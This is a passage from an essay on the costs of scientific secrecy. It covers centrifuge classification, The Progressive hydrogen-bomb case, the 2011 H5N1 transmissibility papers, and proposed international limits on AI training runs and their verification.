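Even a secret that delays a rival has drawbacks for its owner, including slower research. Wilhelm Groth, a leading German centrifuge scientist, told the Atomic Energy Commission in 1960 that state secrecy would discourage research and investment, though he allowed that it might do a little to limit the spread of weapons. At the end of 1966, only 495 Americans had clearance to see centrifuge information, compared with 20,000 for the older enrichment method. Zippe had to leave, and he later recalled American officials telling him that a foreigner had no right to work in a classified field. American research continued, and nobody has measured how much these restrictions slowed it.

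Secrecy can also make innocent work look suspicious. West German officials worried that classified centrifuge research would look like a weapons programme, which their country had promised not to have.

Classifying research also signals to outsiders that it is worth finding. In August 1960, someone leaked the allies' ongoing talks to the trade journal *Nucleonics Week*. A German diplomat complained that if this was a sample of classification, his government might be better off without it. In October, *The New York Times* put the centrifuge on its front page. Burr notes that the coverage made the machine's potential better known around the world. It also gave far more people a reason to read Zippe's reports, which had been available for some time.

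Secrecy can also give a government false confidence. A government can count its uranium and notice when some is missing, but nothing goes missing when someone copies an idea or discovers it independently. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, American intelligence stated firmly that China had no centrifuge technology, although Chinese engineers were by then working on their second generation of machines. The error, which classification did not cause, shows how long a government could go on believing that its secret was safe.

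### *The Progressive*

The 1979 case against *The Progressive* shows how a secret can attract attention. Three years earlier, Herbert York, a former head of the Livermore laboratory, had published a history of the decision to build the hydrogen bomb, in which he argued that secrecy had prevented a real debate. Wellerstein gives examples of what the public did not hear, including that building hydrogen bombs would slow the production of atomic bombs, and that American cities were more exposed to hydrogen bombs than Soviet cities were. But York also told readers that "one truly central technological fact" was still secret and that he would not reveal it.

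Howard Morland, the journalist who wrote the article for *The Progressive*, took this as a challenge. York had told him that a single idea was missing, which made the search much easier. Morland spent two years reading public sources and talking to physicists without clearances, but he also interviewed former laboratory staff, and the government suspected that he had received classified information. His success therefore does not clearly show how much the open literature contains.

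To stop the article, government lawyers had to persuade a judge that it was dangerous, which told everyone following the case that Morland was at least close to the truth. If they had ignored him, readers would have had to decide whether a journalist with little scientific training had got it right. The case made headlines, and officials accidentally released classified documents during it. The court's order delayed publication for about six months.

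Few people seemed to care about the secret of the hydrogen bomb once it was out. Morland recalled that reporters at his press conference listened politely but showed little interest. Some of his allies in the movement against nuclear weapons thought he had not helped it. For the rest of the Cold War, no country that lacked a hydrogen bomb built one, with the possible exception of Israel. This suggests that the idea had not been the main barrier. But a hydrogen bomb requires an ordinary atomic bomb first, so few of the countries that lacked a hydrogen bomb could have used what Morland had found. His article might have mattered more if a dozen more countries had built atomic bombs.

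### The bird flu papers

Biologists faced a similar decision in 2011, this time before publication. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another.

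*Science* was considering Fouchier's paper, and *Nature* was considering Kawaoka's. The American government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity what to do. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The next month, flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such work, which they later extended to a year. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

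The board reviewed revised versions at the end of March 2012 and reversed its advice, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The revised papers explained the risks more clearly. Fouchier's made clear that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it. Members also heard that the details could help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Nobody had found a lawful and practical way to give the full methods only to the scientists who needed them. Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that the organisers had arranged the meeting to favour publication.

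Kawaoka's paper came out in May and Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence. The dispute delayed both papers by about half a year.

Cutting the papers could not have made the work fully secret again. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011, so other virologists already knew that such a virus was possible and roughly how he had made it. The board could withhold only the exact values and the detailed methods. That might have slowed a less skilled group more than an expert laboratory, which could repeat much of the work. The disagreement was therefore largely about which group to fear. Nobody is known to have misused the papers, but this does not settle the disagreement, because we would expect the same result if the danger was small or if it was real but rare.

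As with the centrifuge, officials acted only after the results existed and other people knew about them. Reviewing the experiments beforehand would have given them more options.

### Banning the research itself

Some proposals for AI take that approach. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would forbid certain research. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, and believe that superintelligence built with anything like present methods could kill everyone.

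The United States and China would lead the agreement. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, about a quarter of what Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for R1. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. The agreement would also prohibit research that makes general AI systems more capable or undermines the monitoring. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would remain legal, and people could keep using existing models.

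Lilienthal's consultants could leave research free because no likely discovery in physics would have let a country build a bomb without fissile material. In AI, better methods can take the place of hardware. If the number of calculations needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, a model that takes 10^24 calculations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need approval. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed could do that many calculations in about 18 days, so a limit on chips alone would stop working within a few years.

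Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the calculations needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Researchers might also find a different approach to AI that needs far less hardware. If the danger is as great as Scher and colleagues think, these are good reasons to restrict research as well as chips.

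Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed treaty, the world would give up useful AI systems, the United States would give up its lead, and companies and investors would lose money. They say governments could abuse the power to track researchers and computers, but think a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more. They also accept that banning research is normally a bad idea and that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

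Enforcement would be difficult even with that will. About two thirds of the innovations Barnett studied needed less hardware than 16 H100s, so researchers could have developed them without breaking the limit on chips. Inspectors would have to watch people instead, and the drafters have not yet decided exactly which research to forbid. In 1940 American physicists could halt publication on fission within weeks because the field was tiny and most of them feared a German bomb. Far more people can contribute to frontier AI research, and many of them do not share the drafters' fears.

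A milder policy would let the research continue and restrict only its publication. The secrecy that leading AI companies already practise has kept them only a few months ahead of the best open-weight models. Further restrictions might extend that lead, but probably not by years. A few months could be valuable to someone with a definite use for them, such as repairing software before attackers get an equally capable model. But the restrictions would also make it harder for independent researchers to check companies' claims about the safety of their systems.

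Any agreement that relies on monitoring also conflicts with secrecy. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a deal in which the United States and China would declare and monitor their largest training runs without having to limit them. To check a declaration, inspectors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily its operator uses them. The same information could reveal how a leading laboratory works and how quickly a country could expand its computing in a crisis. Each government would therefore want to show less, which would leave the other less certain and likely to ask for more. Daley expects AI to make this worse by helping analysts learn more from the same information.

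The consultants of 1946 accepted that control would require disclosure, but they expected others to discover soon what they were offering to disclose. Companies and governments today would be exposing current work to a direct competitor. To partly address this, Daley proposes monitoring that confirms whether a training run followed the rules and reveals as little else as possible. Researchers have demonstrated ways to reduce unintended disclosure in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that these methods would work against a determined state.
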